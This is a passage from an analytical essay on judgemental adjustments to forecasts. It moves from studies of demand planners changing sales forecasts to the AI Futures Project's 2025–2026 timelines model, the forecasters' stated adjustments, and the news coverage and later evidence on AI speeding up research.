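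The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues saw this as a sign of optimism about sales.

An earlier working paper by the same four researchers gives more detail. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied three manufacturers that forecast monthly and a retailer that forecast weekly. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8% and 14% in its two product groups. These are the average errors, as a percentage of actual demand, for the forecasts that planners changed:

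| Adjustment | Error of the computer's forecast | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% | 65% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% | 29% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments increased their average error but reduced their median error from 20% to 18%, so a minority of bad misses must have caused the increase. The retailer's upward adjustments worsened both the average and the median error, and half of them went in the wrong direction. When manufacturers raised a forecast, they chose the right direction 74% of the time for larger adjustments and 55% for smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues suggested that planners make large changes only when they believe their information is reliable.

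Later evidence is less encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only slightly more than half of the products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved accuracy, while upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant or weak cues, and there was little evidence that they made good use of relevant information the computer lacked. Statistically correcting for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

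Laboratory experiments help explain why results vary so much. Fildes and colleagues recount in the working paper that people often adjust forecasts when they have no additional information, partly because they see patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept doing it even while a display showed that the changes were costing them money. Adjustments for a specific event that the statistics leave out, such as a sales promotion, are likely to help if the information about the event is reliable.

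### From monthly sales to a single event

These results give some support to adjusting for a known omission. Lifland's adjustment for a possible shortage of training data was more like allowing for a promotion than reacting to noise. The analogy is loose, because a planner knows that a promotion is coming and has often seen how earlier ones affected sales, whereas no one has seen a data shortage delay an automated coder.

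The finding about direction doesn't carry over to AI forecasts. Planners may raise forecasts because they hope to sell more, but people forecasting AI have no equally obvious bias. Someone who fears AI may find a later date a relief, while an earlier date makes their work seem more urgent. The company data give no reason to think that moving an AI forecast later is safer than moving it earlier.

The comparison in the companies was also between human judgement and a statistical forecast based mostly on past sales. In the AI 2027 supplements, judgement had already shaped the model's parameters, so comparing the model's output with the adjusted forecast would test a second round of judgement against the first. An adjustment that made the forecast less accurate might mean that the forecaster should have trusted the model, or only that a parameter already reflected the same doubt.

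Planners also get feedback that AI forecasters don't. The working paper covers only forecasts for the next week or month, and planners could see their recent errors when they met to agree on the next forecast. Even so, about a third of the manufacturers' adjustments went the wrong way, and the share was no lower in the period right after a wrong-way adjustment, so quick feedback did not guarantee learning. A forecaster predicting an unprecedented event several years away has even less feedback to learn from.

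A single outcome is weak evidence about whether an adjustment was right. In the invented example that opened this account of adjustments, the model gave a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and the forecaster gave it 41%. If the milestone arrives by then, the evidence favours the model by 50 to 41, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the forecaster by 59 to 50. Both ratios are about 1.2 to 1. If 41% is the correct probability, it would take about 180 independent questions like this one, on average, for the evidence to favour the forecaster by 20 to 1.

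Forecasters could build such a record faster by publishing both numbers for many questions that resolve within months, such as benchmark scores or company revenues. Success on those questions would show that a forecaster can improve on a model of near-term trends. It would be weaker evidence that the forecaster can adjust a forecast of events several years away for wars, bans or flaws in the model.

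## The revised model and its explained adjustments, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines and takeoff models with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. The announcement included each forecaster's final view alongside the model's output, and this time Lifland and Kokotajlo explained the difference in writing.

The simulation extends METR's time-horizon trend to the automated coder (AC), allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI that speeds up research. After that, the pace of progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI with the taste of the best human researcher counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and makes human researchers unnecessary. The next milestone is TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually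 all cognitive tasks, followed by ASI. The AI Futures Project calls the model's step from research skill to these general abilities very rough.

With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if doublings kept getting easier, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from estimating a smaller effect of AI on research before the SC arrives, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Three other changes added roughly a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and revised parameters. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

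### Known omissions and unknown errors

Lifland set a later date for the AC to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. He wanted a smaller allowance for mistakes than in April because he and his colleagues had tested the new model far more thoroughly. The total adjustment was about a year and a half, similar to April's, but part of it was now for data. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would make the predicted date a little later, at least where AI-generated data can't fully replace real data. He did not say how many months each reason added.

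He adjusted the takeoff forecast the other way, raising the chance that ASI arrives within one year of AC from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips or automates the wider economy, as well as companies' ability to switch to research that needs less computing power. Chip production takes longer to speed up than software, which fits the much larger change in the three-year figure.

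The formula for model uncertainty shows that this second change can't be ordinary doubt about the model. If c is the credence that the model is sound and q is the chance of ASI within three years if it isn't, then

0.60 = 0.43c + (1 − c)q

Since q can't exceed 1, c can't exceed 0.40/0.57, or about 0.70. A forecaster who moved from 43% to 60% only because they doubted the model would therefore have to think it at least 30% likely to be unsound. At exactly 30%, they would also have to be certain of a takeoff within three years if the model was unsound. If q is 0.80, c falls to 0.54. Vague distrust of a model doesn't justify such confidence in a fast takeoff, and Lifland thought that unknown mistakes, taken alone, suggested a slower one.

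His main reason was that the model lacked automated chip production. He already knew the model was incomplete, so he was estimating what a fuller model would give, and doubt about unknown errors applies to that fuller model. As an invented example, suppose that adding the missing automation would raise 43% to 65%, that the forecaster is 85% confident in the result, and that the chance is 32% if the fuller model is wrong too. The final figure is 0.85 × 65% + 0.15 × 32%, or 60%. The published change of 17 points would then combine a 22-point rise from the added automation with a 5-point fall from doubt about unknown errors. A modeller can check the rise by building the missing part, but can check the fall only by finding mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

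In January 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified how the adjustments changed the dates. Lifland's final AC median was about 1.5 years later than the model's, and his final TED-AI median, around the start of 2035, was 1.5 years earlier. The adjustments therefore shortened the time between the two medians by about three years. Anyone who had concluded from the April table that Lifland thinks his models' dates are too early would have moved the TED-AI date later, whereas he moved it earlier.

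### Trusting the model over an intuition

Kokotajlo's intuition was that the AC was less than five years away and that events would follow the AI 2027 scenario a year or two late. The model's results conflicted with this, and he decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He therefore moved to later dates and wrote that he was mostly going with the model.

He still listed considerations on both sides. He was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. Assuming steady exponential growth instead of accelerating growth moved his AC date five years later, to 2034, though using a faster recent doubling time brought it back to 2030. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it made up most of the world economy gave a date in the early 2030s. He also listed caution as a reason for later dates and some private information as a reason for earlier ones. He kept the model's median but widened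 the distribution in both directions, to a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

An unchanged median can therefore hide several adjustments that cancel out. If Kokotajlo had published only the two medians, readers might have inferred that he accepted the model entirely. His written reasons correct that impression, although readers cannot assess the private information among them.

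### Newspapers and the wrong pair of numbers

Publishing more numbers also gave readers more ways to mix them up. The January clarification responded to articles about a supposed delay in the forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the old *mode*, 2027, with the new *model output* at median parameters. They also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the project's website was showing results for Lifland's parameters.

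The comparison mixes three differences. The mode of these forecasts falls earlier than the median, the model output differs from the final forecast, and Lifland expected later dates than Kokotajlo. Only a change in one person's median for one milestone measures how far that person's view has moved. Kokotajlo's final TED-AI median was 2028 in April 2025 and had since moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030.

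A date "with median parameters" comes from running the model once with every parameter at its median. It can be far from the median date, which is the median of thousands of runs with varying parameters. The clarification's table lists the two separately, along with the modal year.

The forecasters accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or new modes prominently. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had included a note since November 2025 explaining that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. After the articles appeared, the project made Kokotajlo's parameters the website's default. Readers are now less likely to mistake Lifland's results for Kokotajlo's, but the default page still shows model output.

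### Judgement moves into the model

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These appear to be final forecasts, because Lifland's earlier median of early 2032 is close to his December final median of mid-2032 and more than a year later than the model's median.

Most of the listed reasons were changes to parameters. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecaster could instead have left that parameter alone and moved the final date earlier, on the grounds that recent models seem better than their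 time horizons suggest. The same impression would then have counted as an adjustment to the model's output instead of being part of it.

By August, the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had three ways to estimate the capability an AC needs, based on time horizons, on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster chose weights for the three, and the simulation combined them. In December, Kokotajlo had weighed revenue outside the model and wished for a trend in coding uplift, and the August model included both.

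A simplified version of the uplift method shows how much it depends on judgement. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. The evidence for current uplift ranged from a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

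All three methods in the full model gave Kokotajlo similar AC dates, which made him slightly more confident. He described the answers as independent, and he had guessed the parameters without calculating the dates. But the methods share the rest of the simulation, including its projections of computing power and its account of how AI speeds up research, so an error there would affect all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simplified model's output before he set his uplift values.

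Because the model already included so much, Kokotajlo's remaining adjustment to the median was one month, based on comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace the AC would arrive in mid-2027, so Kokotajlo moved his median slightly earlier. Lifland repeated his two reasons from December nearly word for word.

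These were the final forecasts for the AC:

| August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Unlike Lifland's takeoff adjustment, Halstead's easily fits the formula for model uncertainty. A forecaster who was 80% confident in the model, and otherwise gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035, would arrive at both of his figures. Halstead's stated reasons included unknown problems, but also outdated investment figures and early signs of human-level research taste, both of which favoured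 earlier dates.

Halstead wrote his takeoff adjustment as a calculation. To allow for automated chip production, he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year takeoff would stay at eight years half the time, and otherwise shrink to five or two. To allow for bottlenecks missing from the model, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months. The limits are still guesses, but readers can change them and see the effect, which they can't do with Lifland's move from 43% to 60%.

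Adjusting whole runs also ensures that the AC arrives before TED-AI in each one. Adjusting milestones separately doesn't guarantee this order. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Kokotajlo's final median for the SAR was December 2028, a month after his median for TED-AI, although an AI that can do virtually everything experts do should be able to do AI research.

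### What "all things considered" left out

From the August update on, the forecasts were also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The project's supplementary materials had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters had not thought much about them and some had assumed there would be none.

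The January clarification had described the all-things-considered forecasts as predictions of what would happen in the world, but that was wrong for at least some of the forecasters. Some of the differences between their published dates may therefore have come from answering different questions. Since August the forecasters have agreed on the question, but "all-things-considered" no longer quite fits their forecasts, because someone who thinks a pause is likely should expect later dates than the ones in the table.

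### November 2026

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

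They then forecast the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

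Their final view was that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and that TED-AI had a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This puts the median for the SAR within 2027, which matches most of the simpler methods and is probably somewhat later than the filtered model's median.

Filtering discards every simulated future that does not match the observation. It is a sound way to update a trusted model, but here it leaves a small and unusual set of runs. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, already moved the dates later. An observation this surprising is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and thought the observation had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. After the observation, the forecaster's confidence in the model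 should fall to about 44%. The filtered date of February 2027 therefore deserves less weight than the model's output did in August. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

Others accepted much of the evidence but not the forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is evidence about the SAR but little evidence about the step from there to TED-AI, which may need slow-to-collect data from outside AI research. The project had called that step very rough, and Lifland's December adjustments had made progress through it faster.

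Tadepalli also doubted that AI was causing most of the acceleration, because Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. He thought the uplift its staff reported was far too high, since even a factor of 7 would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. A survey at OpenAI implied a factor of about 1.3. If he is right, 1.7 is too high, and so is the probability of a SAR in 2027, whichever method is used.

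### The 2030 forecast in hindsight

In April 2025, Lifland had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's date of December 2028, because he suspected flaws in the model and other methods seemed to give later dates.

The first mistakes discovered in the model supported Lifland, who had allowed for errors of this kind before he knew what they were. A coding error in the benchmarks-and-gaps model had made its dates too early, by about nine months at the median according to Lifland and Jurkovic. The neglect of diminishing returns had also pushed the date earlier. In December 2025, Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked more right than December 2028.

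That verdict judged both earlier dates against the new model's forecast, which put the SC around 2032. By that standard both were too early, and 2030 was merely closer. By November 2026 the new model had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and its authors expected a SAR in 2027. To count as an SC, a SAR must also be fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers, but a company that had automated its research in 2027 would probably get there before 2030. The latest forecasts therefore point back towards the original model's date, or an earlier one. Kokotajlo's SC median in April 2025 was 2028, almost the same as the original model's.

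The April model contained errors that made its dates too early, and it may also have contained errors or omissions that made them too late. Lifland was right that the code had undiscovered mistakes, but it is less clear whether he was right to expect them on balance to favour later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, including AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. This is some evidence against treating a later date as the cautious choice, though it covers a short period.

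Nobody can score the 2030 forecast yet. The AI Futures Project has not declared that either the AC or the SC has been reached. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But that threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a company can cross it while still needing human programmers.

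A deliberate slowdown would make scoring harder still. If governments or companies slow development and the SC arrives in 2030, Lifland's final date will have been more accurate than the model's. But the model's date assumed no slowdown, and Lifland justified his adjustment by citing flaws in the model and evidence from other methods, so we would learn little from the result about whether his reasons were good.
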